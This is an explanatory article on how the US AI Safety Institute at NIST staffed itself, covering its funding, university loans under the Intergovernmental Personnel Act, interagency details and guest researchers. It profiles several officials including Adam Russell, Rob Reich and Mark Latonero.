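# Temporary and Borrowed Staff at the US AI Safety Institute

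## The institute and its hiring problem

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. The department announced the institute in November 2023, and the office still exists under its third name. Its job was to test the most advanced AI models, write guidance for the companies that build them, and do research on AI safety. Some of its staff came on loan from universities and other federal agencies, some were guest researchers who never became federal employees, and some were new federal employees without full job protection.

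### NIST and its new task

NIST works on measurement, such as how to define a unit, calibrate an instrument, or check that a product meets a standard. In the slides *AI Innovation Lab*, NIST's chief AI advisor, Elham Tabassi (2024), described the agency's role as helping industry develop "valid, scientifically rigorous methods, metrics and standards." The agency does not regulate companies. Its January 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI systems.

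In February 2024 NIST had roughly 3,400 employees and an annual budget of just over $1.6 billion, according to VentureBeat, which described the agency as underfunded. Employees were only about half of the people working there, since NIST also had about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdocs, according to Bloomberg Government's December 2024 article *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. Tabassi's slides from June 2024 include a similar mix among the 18 people she named on two NIST AI teams. Three were "associates," NIST's word for people who work there under an agreement without being federal employees, and three more were students or participants in a research placement program.

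In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department, and NIST within it, tasks with deadlines. The American and British governments each announced an AI safety institute at the first AI Safety Summit the following month. In February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic aide who had helped write the order, as the American institute's first director and Tabassi as its first chief technology officer.

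In an interview on July 31, 2024, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kelly divided the institute's work into testing, guidance and research. The transcript was published as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*. She wanted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems available, to be tested before release for risks including cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. The guidance would tell developers how to test for such risks and reduce them, and the research was meant to improve both.

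The institute could not compel anyone to take part in testing. The leading developers had made voluntary commitments, to the White House and elsewhere, to cooperate. Biden's order placed one duty on companies, to report to the government on models above a certain threshold of computing power, but Kelly said that another Commerce office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had authority over that reporting. The quality of the institute's staff was therefore unusually important, because a company has little reason to give an unreleased model to testers who understand it less well than its own engineers do.

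### An office without a statute

The U.S. Department of Commerce traced the institute to President Biden's direction and to the responsibilities his executive order had assigned to the department, in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, a release that NIST dated February 7, 2024. No act of Congress created the institute. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and can set them tasks and deadlines, but only Congress can appropriate money.

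The institute was a unit of NIST and had no statute of its own. Its federal employees were NIST employees, and its money came from what Congress gave NIST each year. A commerce secretary could rename it or change its priorities without new legislation, as happened in 2025. A statute could have given it a fixed list of duties, an authorized budget, and perhaps its own hiring powers.

Members of Congress tried to give the institute a firmer legal basis. A Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, contained a section on the institute. In September 2024 Kelly cited pending bipartisan legislation as a sign that the institute had support in both parties. The office still had no statute in June 2026, when a House committee advanced another bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

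President Donald Trump rescinded the Biden order behind the institute soon after he returned to office in January 2025, but this did not undo the institute (Fortune, 2025). One likely reason is that by then it was part of an agency with its own legal powers, and Congress had funded it at least once.

### The first money

The institute's first payment came late. In February 2024 Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the AI nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told VentureBeat that the institute was "an unfunded mandate." Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reports that four senators, two from each party, had asked the Senate Appropriations Committee in January for $10 million in the budget for fiscal 2024, which had begun the previous October. Congress had not yet passed a full budget for the Commerce Department, and MeriTalk reported that at the start of March the department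 was still running at fiscal 2023 funding levels, which were set before the institute existed.

Biden signed the final bill on March 9, The Ripon Advance reported. The four senators welcomed "$10 million in initial funding" in *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024). Senate Democrats, announcing the same money on behalf of Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, wrote "up to $10 million," which is a maximum, not a guaranteed amount. The bill also modestly cut NIST's overall budget, leaving the agency little room to add money from elsewhere.

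Ten million dollars, about 0.6% of NIST's annual budget, had to cover salaries, offices in Washington and San Francisco, and testing. Asked about resources that September in TIME's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), Kelly said the institute had what it needed to fulfill its mandate under the order, though a serving director would be unlikely to tell a magazine otherwise. She also said senators of both parties had told her, "we gave you 10 million, but it should have been 100 million." The allocation was still $10 million a year in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

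The duration of the institute's funding mattered for hiring as well as the amount. A permanent employee is a cost for many years, but the institute had a one-year appropriation and no statute that gave it reason to expect a second. Kelly spoke of building "an enduring capacity," but a cautious manager in her position had good reason to prefer people on fixed terms.

### Why ordinary hiring fit badly

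The institute needed people who could test frontier models for dangerous abilities. In 2024 many of these people worked for the companies whose models it planned to test, and others worked at a few universities and research groups. Kelly said at CSIS that she was recruiting from MIT and Stanford and had teams coming from leading safety labs. Her head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers.

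Pay was the most obvious obstacle. Federal salaries follow set scales with a legal ceiling, and AI companies could offer far more. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly, said her recruits "could be making a gazillion dollars in the private sector," and she replied that the number of "patriots" in the field was inspiring. Public spirit may well bring a researcher to Washington for a year or two, but it is a weaker reason to spend a career there. A professor who can take leave also gives up much less than one who has to resign.

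Speed was another problem. An ordinary competitive federal hire starts with a public notice, after which officials rate and rank the applicants. The successful candidate then goes through background checks before starting work. The institute took about three months just to announce its director. Chowdhury told VentureBeat that this pace was not unusual, given all the vetting.

Biden's order left little time for any of this. Tabassi's slides listed NIST's due dates from June 26, 2024, to January 26, 2025. One of the busiest was July 26, 2024, 270 days after the order, when NIST had to deliver a guide to secure software development for AI, a companion to its risk framework for generative AI, and a plan for international work on standards. Biden had signed the institute's first appropriation only 20 weeks earlier.

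NIST met that deadline, and Kelly told CSIS that the government had not missed any under the order. This is some evidence that the staffing problem was less severe than it looked. But these documents drew on work that NIST's existing staff had been doing for years. Testing frontier models was new, and it moved more slowly. Nearly nine months after the institute was announced, Kelly was still saying she was "excited to begin" testing models before release.

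The number of existing NIST employees who had experience with frontier models is not public, but it was probably small. Bloomberg Government observed that the agency was best known for the physical sciences, and Kelly, in slides presented alongside Tabassi's, described direct testing of frontier models as a "new government capability." Allen recalled that when companies first promised to let the government test their models, he had wondered who in the government was qualified to do it. Kelly answered by pointing to Christiano and the people arriving from the safety labs.

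NIST could also have paid outsiders to do more of the work, but that was difficult too. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties complained that NIST had not announced a competitive process for research grants connected to the institute, VentureBeat reported. They were particularly concerned about a planned partnership with the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Later, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposed a more ambitious use of outsiders in the form of a new federally funded research center. It argued that no existing federal institution had the flexibility, scale and technical depth that the Commerce Department needed for AI. Outside organizations run such centers under contract, so their researchers are not civil servants and are exempt from the usual federal hiring rules.

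Borrowing staff was quicker than hiring them. A researcher on loan already has an employer, and often someone else has agreed to pay their salary. Staff from other federal agencies have usually had a background check. But a loan has an end date, and another institution may have a say in it.

### How many people

Public headcounts for 2024 are scarce. Kelly gave no number in her July interview and described the institute as a "growing startup." *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, an October 2024 policy brief by Araujo, Fort and Guest, gives the clearest figure, "around a dozen staff." The British institute had more than 30 researchers on its technical team by May 2024, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

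The American figure does not separate permanent employees from people on loan, and there appears to be no public count of the staff by status. Only individual cases can be documented, mostly those of senior people whose appointments the department announced, so any claim about proportions is inference. Still, the staff numbered about 12, so each departure removed roughly 8% of the workforce.

### Three names

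The office's name has changed twice, and the name in use usually shows which period a document comes from.

| Name | In use | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute (AISI) | November 2023 to June 2025 | The Commerce Department announced it after Biden's executive order |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to fall 2026 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on June 3, 2025 |
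| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since fall 2026 | The name followed Trump's order of September 29, 2026, on the term "super intelligence" |

FedScoop judged in 2025 that the office's primary role under its second name was "more or less the same." The third name reflects Trump's order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The exact date of the latest renaming is unclear, but Reuters used the new name on October 12 in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

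### Who employs, who pays, who can end it

In the interview where she complained about funding, Chowdhury also gave a reason for optimism. She said NIST's people were federal employees, not political appointees, so the work was "not at the whims of whoever is in power." That fairly describes a career civil servant with full job protection, but it applies much less to a professor on leave, a guest researcher, or an employee in the first year of a federal job. Chowdhury's own case shows how easily the categories blur, since Tabassi's slides listed her as a NIST associate four months after the interview.

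It matters who employed each person at the institute, who paid them, and who could end the arrangement. NIST employs and pays its permanent staff, and can dismiss them within the limits of civil service law. For other staff, these roles can be split between institutions. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the political scientist Rob Reich would join as a senior advisor, it described him as "on public service leave from Stanford University." This means he had a post to return to, but it does not show whether Stanford or NIST paid his salary, or which of them could have ended the arrangement.

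## Staff lent by universities

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 allows a university to lend a professor to a federal agency for a few years, usually called an IPA assignment. Adam Russell of the University of Southern California (USC) joined the institute on an IPA assignment in the spring of 2024, and Reich very probably came the same way. They held two of the seven leadership posts, so the institute depended on borrowed academics from the start.

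### How an IPA assignment works

The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* allows the head of a federal agency to arrange an assignment with a state or local government, a university, or certain other organizations. The lender and the employee must agree, and the agency head must judge that the work will benefit both sides. The regulation, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, adds tribal governments, federally funded research centers, and nonprofits that provide research, education or advice to governments or universities. Ordinary companies are not on the list, so the institute could not use an IPA assignment to borrow an engineer from OpenAI or Anthropic.

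A person lent by a university must have worked there for at least 90 days in a career position. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, explains the rules in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The rules exclude students who work as research or teaching assistants, so a computer science professor would normally qualify, but most of that professor's doctoral students would not.

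Before the work starts, the agency, the lender and the employee make a written agreement. OPM wants it to cover the job, supervision, goals, dates and division of costs. It should also give the employee the right to return to the old job, or to one with comparable pay, duties and seniority. OPM does not have to approve the agreement.

The agency and the lender negotiate how to split the costs. The agency may pay all, some or none of them, and OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should pay the larger share. For *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed 53 agreements from the Departments of Defense and Energy, the General Services Administration and NASA. These agencies most often repaid the lender for all or most of the person's salary, benefits and travel.

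Some agencies have tried to get lenders to pay more of the cost. The Department of Energy asked them to cover at least 15% of salary and benefits. Lenders did so in seven of the nine Energy agreements that GAO examined, which saved the department about $33,000 per assignment. NASA introduced a 10% target in 2008 but dropped it two years later because most of the universities it worked with couldn't afford it. Stanford apparently paid the whole cost for Reich, which is generous by comparison.

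An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more if the parties agree. After four continuous years, the person has to return to the university for at least 12 months before taking another assignment. A break of 60 days or less does not restart the four-year count. Federal employees lent to outside bodies also face a limit of six years on assignment over a career, but the regulation sets no such limit for professors lent to an agency.

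Either the agency or the lender can end the assignment at any time. The side that ends it early should give 30 days' notice and its reasons "where possible." The assignment also ends automatically if the person stops working for the lender. GAO's sample included people who lost their places at the agency because they had resigned or retired from their home organizations.

### Appointment or detail

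Under the U.S. Code, a person on an IPA assignment either receives a temporary federal appointment without the usual competition or is on detail, which means working at the agency while remaining the lender's employee.

| | Federal appointment | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Employer during the loan | The agency, for most purposes | The lender, for most purposes |
| Salary | The agency pays, on federal scales | The lender pays, and the agency makes up any shortfall against the federal rate for the job |
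| Repaying the lender for salary | Not allowed | Allowed, in full or in part |
| Retirement plan | Normally the lender's | The lender's |
| Federal ethics laws | Apply | Apply |

The difference between an appointment and a detail matters most for well-paid people. A professor who earns more than the federal rate would take a pay cut on an appointment. On detail, the professor keeps the university salary and the agency can repay the university. This is probably one reason all four agencies in GAO's review used only details.

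OPM's current guidance allows assignees of both kinds to lead projects, assign work and set deadlines, but not to write federal employees' annual reviews or to discipline or reward them. Agencies' earlier practices varied. NASA officials told GAO that assignees in supervisory posts handled all of these tasks, while the General Services Administration did not let assignees supervise anyone. Under the current guidance, a borrowed executive could write the institute's strategy, but a federal employee would have to manage the staff who carried it out.

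### Adam Russell

Russell, an anthropologist, had spent about ten years managing research programs at DARPA and IARPA, which fund research for the US military and intelligence agencies. In 2024 he was running the AI division of USC's Information Sciences Institute. Raimondo named him chief vision officer on April 16 in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, which also introduced Christiano and Reich. According to NIST's profile *Adam Russell* (2024), his job was to shape the institute's strategy, help carry it out, and explain it to outsiders.

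NIST did not mention an IPA assignment in that profile. The clearest evidence of one is the USC Information Sciences Institute's staff biography *Adam Russell*, which describes him as serving "on IPA to the Department of Commerce" to help set up the AI Safety Institute. The lender is a party to every IPA agreement, so USC was in a good position to know. The biography does not show whether he had a federal appointment or was on detail, or how much of his salary USC paid.

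It does credit him with developing the institute's Strategic Vision, which came out in May 2024, about a month after Raimondo announced his appointment. A document like this suits a short loan because it draws on an experienced person's judgment, has a clear end, and stays with the agency afterward.

Russell's departure date is harder to establish. *Researchers have to ask themselves how AI can be used for nefarious* (Moothedath, November 20, 2024) introduced him as director of the USC division and host of its podcast. He might have been back at USC by then, but NIST had also called him the division's director while he was working for the government. A later event notice, Tethics & Chill's *Inside the Guardrails*, described him and Reich as former officials "fresh from their roles." Reich left in January 2025, so Russell had probably left by the first half of that year.

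USC's biography of Russell lists two other IPA assignments. While he was at the University of Maryland, he went on loan to help launch ARPA-H, a federal agency for health research. According to Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, he is now on loan to the National Science Foundation, where he runs X-Labs, a $1.5 billion program for large scientific bets. Ruiz called him "a serial founder of government institutions." Incoming assignees face no career limit, so someone can do this for decades, and each new office gets a founder who is experienced but likely to leave.

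### Rob Reich

Reich is a political philosopher who had taught at Stanford for 25 years and had never worked for the federal government. As senior advisor, he was to advise the institute and lead its work with civil society organizations, such as nonprofits, universities and professional associations, according to NIST's *Robert Reich* (2024). In Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor to the U.S. AI* (2024), an interview from that spring, he said the government needed to hear from more than companies and their technical experts.

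The same interview included a note that Stanford's Scholars in Service program had made his leave possible "in part." The program helped faculty spend time in government or at a nonprofit. It offered salary support for up to two quarters of the academic year and help with travel and housing, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Scholars in Service*. Faculty could extend their leave with sabbatical time. The rules for the 2023 round, in the Haas Center for Public Service's *Scholars in Service Program*, also required the consent of the applicant's department chair and dean. A university leave program like this settles whether a professor may go and who pays the salary, but the professor's legal status at the agency has to come from a separate arrangement.

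Reich's leave from Stanford was most likely an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), although NIST and Stanford called it a leave and did not use that term. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk given at the AI safety organization FAR.AI on March 12, 2025, Reich (2025) said that Stanford had loaned him to the government and that he "didn't cost the government anything." He then described a law under which outside bodies, often universities or foundations, can pay for people to become full-time federal employees, which is a fair lay description of the IPA. Tethics & Chill also linked both men to "formal exchange programs like IPAs," although an event organizer's wording is weak evidence.

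If Reich was on an IPA assignment, it was almost certainly a detail, because NIST would have had to pay his salary if it had appointed him. In that case, his phrase about "full time employees" is slightly inaccurate, because the law treats a person on detail as a federal employee for purposes such as ethics and legal liability, but not for pay. He could instead have been a guest researcher, whom NIST also would not have employed, but that fits his description of the law less well. Most likely, Stanford employed and paid Reich while he worked for NIST, and either institution could have ended the arrangement.

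Reich left by choice on January 17, 2025, the Friday before Trump's inauguration, after about nine months of full-time work. He said he had seriously considered staying. But he had been spending his sabbatical on the job, and he wanted the months left before September for his own projects. He also could not tell what would happen to the institute under the new administration. An IPA assignment could have run until April 2026 even without an extension, so the legal limit did not affect his decision.

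### The institute as Reich saw it

Reich's talk is useful because few people who worked at the institute have described it publicly at length. He recalled being about the fifth hire, on the same day as Christiano. He said the money was "basically couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget and that Congress had never authorized or funded the institute. He was right that no statute authorized it, but Congress had passed its first appropriation shortly before he arrived.

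Reich also remembered more colleagues than the dozen or so that Araujo, Fort and Guest had reported. He estimated that 20 to 25 people attended a team retreat in the summer of 2024. He was speaking from memory, and the retreat may have included guest researchers or others whom the published figure left out. If his number is closer, each departure reduced the institute's staff by 4% or 5%.

Someone at that retreat thanked the group for giving up higher pay in industry. Reich objected that they were working on the most consequential technology of the century in the legitimate institutions of a powerful democracy, and said he could not see why anyone would prefer a startup. This is a good recruiting argument, but it was easier for Reich to make, because his university was still paying him, than for a colleague who had resigned from a company.

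Reich divided the work into three parts. One was the science of testing. He was scathing about red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, because each company invented its own version and there were no common standards. The institute wanted tests that others could repeat. The second part, which fell mainly to Christiano, was to build and run the tests that companies had agreed to and to negotiate the terms of access to their models. The institute stressed that it did not certify models as safe, since it tested only for a narrow set of risks.

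The third part was to spread these practices at home and abroad. Reich's job description from NIST assigned him civil society groups, but the task he singled out was helping to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten government members, not including China. Whether to invite China had been a difficult question. A network of democracies would exclude it, but one built on open science and shared tests would have reason to admit any willing government. Reich said a third option was to stay deliberately vague.

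He said that the vast majority of the people hired under Biden were still at the institute in March 2025. Kelly and a few others had left, as far as he knew by choice. He was more worried that cuts to probationary employees across the government might "unintentionally disembowel" the institute. By then he had been gone for almost two months, so his knowledge of the period after January was secondhand.

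### What the loans bought and what they cost

Officials at all four agencies in GAO's review said they could bring someone in on an IPA assignment faster than they could hire a permanent employee or a contractor. They mostly found people through existing professional relationships and did not advertise. But they still ran the same background checks as for permanent staff, and the lender can be slow too. For its 2023 round, Scholars in Service took applications in January for placements that could begin in June at the earliest. There is little evidence that loans saved the institute time. Reich started on the same day as Christiano, about two months after Raimondo named the director.

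The financial savings are clearer. When the leadership team was announced, Axios reported that NIST was short of cash and was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out key parts of Biden's order. Reich guessed that one of the main reasons he was chosen was that he cost nothing. Agencies also told GAO that staff loans were useful when they had money for a position now but could not count on it later, as was the case at the institute.

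DARPA officials told GAO that academics also liked the chance to work on major federal projects without giving up tenure. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser, first came to the White House from Georgetown University on an IPA assignment, before the institute existed. It also reports complaints about conflicts of interest. Reich called Buchanan one of the chief architects of Biden's order.

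The main drawback is that the agency cannot easily keep good people. OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent appointments to the people they borrow, because the program is not meant to lead to a new career. Assignees also have jobs waiting elsewhere, which makes it easy to leave when the institution is in trouble. Reich's departure three days before a change of president is a mild example. A permanent employee with the same doubts would have had more reason to wait and see.

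NIST kept Russell's strategy, and the network that Reich helped launch could exist without him. But NIST may have lost the relationships Reich had built over nine months with foreign officials and civil society groups, which are difficult to hand over. No public account shows whether anyone took over his contacts or whether NIST filled either man's post. The loss was probably modest, because both had worked on things that could be finished. A two-year loan would be a poor fit for testing frontier models, because testers learn from each model how to examine the next one, and a lab may be more open with people it already knows.

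NIST also cannot rely on borrowing professors for free. Stanford Impact Labs lists Scholars in Service as no longer active, so a Stanford professor who wanted to work at the institute as Reich did would need other funding, and NIST might have to pay.

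## Staff from other agencies, and guest researchers

Three of the institute's seven leaders, Mara Campbell, Mark Latonero and Elizabeth Kelly, came from other federal offices. There is good evidence of employment status only for Latonero, who was almost certainly a NIST employee returning from a loan to the White House. Kelly probably received a new appointment, and Campbell's status is unclear. NIST also works with thousands of guest researchers and other people who are not federal employees, but no guest researcher at the institute in 2024 has been confirmed by name.

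### Details and transfers

A detail is a temporary loan of a federal employee to another position or set of duties. The employee keeps the salary and benefits of the home post and returns to it afterward, according to *Details and Temporary Assignments*, a US Geological Survey personnel policy. The Indian Health Service, another federal agency, tells its managers that a detail involves no formal change of position. An employee detailed to a more senior job therefore gets no raise.

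In a transfer, the person changes employer. NIST would have paid the salary of an official who transferred there, and the old agency would normally have had no duty to take the official back. Personnel officials call a permanent move within one department a reassignment, but the employee gives up the old post in that case too.

The two agencies arrange a detail between themselves. 18F, a technology team at the General Services Administration, required employees to get approval from their supervisor and the director of their business unit, according to its staff guide, *Details with Other Agencies*. The agencies then made an agreement to which the employee was not a party. A professor on an IPA assignment, by contrast, has to agree to the terms. Either agency can usually end a detail early, depending on their agreement.

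18F also expected the borrowing agency to pay the employee's salary. The reason is partly legal, since Congress gives each agency money for particular purposes, and paying an employee to do another agency's work may fall outside them. In *Non-Reimbursable Detail Agreements*, the Commerce Department's lawyers presumed that lending staff without reimbursement is unlawful unless a statute allows it. They made an exception when the work is related to the lending agency's own and the loan helps that agency do what Congress funded it to do. An agency with its own AI programs might have been able to lend the institute a researcher for free under that exception. Otherwise, the institute would probably have had to pay for a borrowed official out of its $10 million.

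Details can last years. Kamie Roberts, a NIST employee, spent six years on detail to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to NIST's *Kamie Roberts*. She then returned to NIST and managed the institute's consortium, a group of more than 290 outside organizations that helped develop guidelines for measuring AI. The rules are tighter for members of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career managers and some political ones. A department can detail them internally for only 120 days at a time, according to the eCFR.

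### Mara Campbell

Campbell came from the Economic Development Administration, a Commerce Department agency that gives grants to local communities. As its deputy chief operating officer, she had managed internal operations for 300 staff at headquarters and six regional offices. In April 2024 Raimondo named her the institute's acting chief operating officer and chief of staff.

No public record appears to show whether she came on detail or moved permanently. Her title was "acting," which would fit a detail, but agencies also give acting titles to permanent employees who fill a post before anyone is formally chosen for it. The wording of the announcement weakly suggests a permanent move. NIST described Russell's and Reich's university jobs in the present tense, but wrote that Campbell had "most recently" served at EDA. Government Executive's *NIST adds 5 new members to its AI Safety Institute*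 called her EDA's former deputy chief operating officer. Someone on detail would still officially have held that job, although NIST might have left out that distinction in a press release.

### Mark Latonero

Raimondo named Latonero the institute's head of international engagement in the same announcement. NIST had lent him to the White House for his previous job, as deputy director of the National AI Initiative Office, so he was not a White House official on loan to NIST.

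NIST hired Mark Latonero to work with foreign policymakers and standards organizations, according to FedScoop's *NIST adds senior policy advisor for artificial intelligence*. He also worked on the AI Risk Management Framework. About a week after NIST released the framework in January 2023, he moved to the White House "on detail" from NIST, according to MeriTalk's *OSTP Taps Mark Latonero for New Role at National AI Initiative Office*. The White House science office still listed him as staff that October (OSTP, 2023).

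An internal NIST staff chart, *Information Technology Laboratory* (2024), shows that Latonero was back at the agency by April 15, 2024, the day before Raimondo announced his new job. It appears to place him in the office that Tabassi ran alongside her work for the institute. The chart uses codes for contractors, guest researchers, people on IPA assignments, and employees on detail into or out of the laboratory. Latonero has no code, so he was very likely an ordinary NIST employee.

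That means no outside organization could have called him back. He was not necessarily a permanent employee, though, because the chart groups permanent employees with those on term appointments, which have an end date.

### Elizabeth Kelly

Before she became director, Kelly worked on financial regulation and technology policy at the White House's National Economic Council. Her NIST profile mentions her "joining NIST" but does not give the terms. She most likely received a new appointment rather than a detail, because political staff at the White House serve at the president's pleasure and usually have no permanent federal post to return to.

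It is not public whether her appointment was career, political or time-limited. The type would have determined how well she was protected against dismissal, although by Reich's account she left by choice in early 2025.

NIST's staff pages usually put "(Fed)" after a federal employee's name, "(Assoc)" after an associate's, and "(Ctr)" after a contractor's. Roberts has "(Fed)" after her name. The brackets are empty on Kelly's page and on NIST's page *Mara Quintero Campbell*. The empty brackets are poor evidence that either woman was not an employee. NIST last updated Kelly's page in June 2025, months after she had left, and the mark may have disappeared when her job ended.

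### What NIST means by an associate

NIST uses "associate" for almost anyone who works there without being on its payroll. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *System of Records Notices* (2016) defines the term to include guest researchers, contractors' staff, students, and employees of other government agencies, so the word alone does not show who employs someone. An official on detail from another agency could be an associate. So could a professor on an IPA assignment, since NIST lets an organization that has signed an IPA agreement sponsor an associate.

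Rumman Chowdhury could therefore be correctly listed as a contractor on the laboratory's April 2024 chart and as an associate in Tabassi's slides two months later.

A guest researcher is one kind of associate. Marshall Child's *Providing NIST Guest Researchers with the Tools they Need* describes a domestic guest researcher as a technically qualified US citizen who is not a NIST employee but works with NIST on research of mutual interest, or does research on its behalf. Foreign guest researchers have a sponsor other than NIST.

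A prospective guest researcher proposes an idea to one of NIST's laboratory divisions, and the laboratory director must approve it. The division then sets the length of the stay, writes a work plan, and decides on any financial help, according to NIST's *NAIS Supporting Statement* (2024). A NIST employee oversees the guest and must take reasonable steps to ensure that the guest can access only the data and facilities they need.

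Guest researchers, unlike people on IPA assignments, can come from companies. The laboratory's guests in 2024 included Vinton Cerf, a Google employee who helped design the internet's basic protocols. The institute could in principle have hosted an engineer from an AI company the same way, but the standard agreement would have made it hard for that engineer to test unreleased models.

### What guest researchers sign

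US citizens sign NIST's *Domestic Associate Agreement* (2015), which covers the project, schedule, start and end dates, and benefit to NIST. Guests give up any claim to government payment for their work, unless they are already federal employees or have funding from a federal grant, contract or similar agreement. In practice, most need a salary from a home institution or another sponsor.

The domestic form has no clause on ending the stay early. An older agreement for foreign guests allowed NIST, the researcher or the researcher's employer to end it at any time. It also required guests to get their own health insurance.

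The domestic agreement also bars guests from projects that may involve another organization's trade secrets, unless NIST approves an exception. An unreleased AI model contains many trade secrets, so the institute would probably have needed an exception for every guest it wanted to involve in testing one. The restriction would matter little for much of NIST's other research.

Confidentiality was another difficulty because results from the domestic guest program are open to the public, according to NIST's *Guest Researchers* (2009). NIST suggests that people who want to keep results confidential use a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research with an outside organization. But the standard guest agreement also bars guests from those projects unless NIST makes an exception. Guest researchers were therefore better suited to the institute's public work, such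 as developing test methods, than to examining a company's next model.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Summary of Ethics Rules for Persons Who Work with the Federal Government* (2022) lists other limits on people who work with the government without being employees. They may not claim to act for the government unless it has authorized them to do so on that specific matter, and they may not use non-public information for private purposes. A guest at the institute could have designed an experiment, but would have needed specific authority to negotiate with a developer for access to its model.

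### Conflicts of interest

Conflict-of-interest rules are looser for guests than for employees. Most NIST employees must file a confidential report on their financial interests, and senior executives must file a public one, according to GAO's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2023). Employees must also stay out of work in which they have a conflict.

NIST asked domestic associates mainly for their employer and education. Only foreign associates had to disclose other positions, sources of research funding, and participation in foreign governments' programs to recruit scientists. NIST reviewed these disclosures before the associates arrived and every year afterward. It turned down only two of about 1,900 foreign associates between fiscal 2020 and 2022. GAO recommended that NIST ask domestic associates for the same information as foreign ones, and NIST agreed.

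GAO was mainly worried about research leaking to foreign governments. At an institute that tested AI models, a more obvious risk was that a guest might own shares in a developer, which the standard domestic disclosures would not have revealed. NIST could have asked for more, because the Commerce Department allows individual agreements to require financial disclosure or to hold guests to the same ethical standards as employees. Whether the institute did so is not public. NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) does apply the agency's rules on honest research to employees and associates, including guests.

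### The university route

Researchers can also work at NIST through the Professional Research Experience Program (PREP). NIST signs five-year agreements with universities, which take on people to work with NIST scientists. The program is open to everyone from undergraduates to professors, according to job notices in Michigan Tech's *PREP Research Associate*. The university handles pay and benefits, and NIST supports the program with federal money.

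Some of the jobs are for experienced people, although the name suggests an internship. In one notice, Michigan Tech advertised for a computer scientist with a PhD, at least five years of relevant experience, and a record of building systems with large language models. The work was to support the Text Retrieval Conference, NIST's annual evaluation of search and related technologies, and included research on automating the evaluation of AI-generated text. The institute needed some of the same skills.

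PREP also lets NIST try people out. In 2026 NIST's Information Technology Laboratory was advertising research posts on AI evaluation, paid through a university or contractor. *ITL Research Associate Opportunities* says that these are not federal jobs but could lead to one for US citizens.

### How common outside staff are at NIST

GAO found that NIST has worked with an average of about 2,500 research associates a year since fiscal 2013. NIST employed nearly 1,400 researchers of its own in fiscal 2022. Child reports 3,883 guest researchers on campus in fiscal 2019. GAO left out associates who do no research, such as cafeteria workers, which may explain Child's higher figure. Annual totals also overstate the outside workforce on a given day, because some associates stay only a few weeks.

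The laboratory's chart gives a count for a single date, April 15, 2024:

| | Information Technology Laboratory | Its Computer Security Division |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent and term employees | 340 | 94 |
| Contractors | 159 | 18 |
| Guest researchers | 89 | 19 |
| PREP researchers | 28 | 1 |
| Others, including students and NIST fellows | 64 | 10 |
| Total | 680 | 142 |

Permanent and term employees held exactly half of the laboratory's positions. But 107 of the 159 contractors were at one cybersecurity center, which relied on a contract with the nonprofit MITRE. Outside that center, permanent and term employees held about 60% of positions.

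By February 2025 the Computer Security Division had 95 federal employees and 65 contractors and guest researchers, a person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. The employee count nearly matches the chart, which makes the source more credible, but the number of contractors and guests is much higher than the 37 of ten months earlier. Either the division had taken on many more, or the source included people the chart counted differently.

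Outsiders made up about 40% of the division by the later count, so the institute's use of borrowed and visiting staff was normal for NIST. But the division had almost 100 employees to carry on the work when a guest left, while the institute had only about a dozen staff, including some on loan.

### Looking for guests at the institute

The closest evidence of guests at the institute is the chart's listing for Tabassi's office, which seems to include about 27 people besides Tabassi and her assistant. Twelve were outsiders: seven contractors, three collaborators who worked off site, one PREP researcher and one person on an IPA assignment. Another was on detail from elsewhere. None had the code for a guest researcher. Some of these people may have helped the institute, since Tabassi was its chief technology officer, but the chart covers the laboratory and does not show who worked for the institute.

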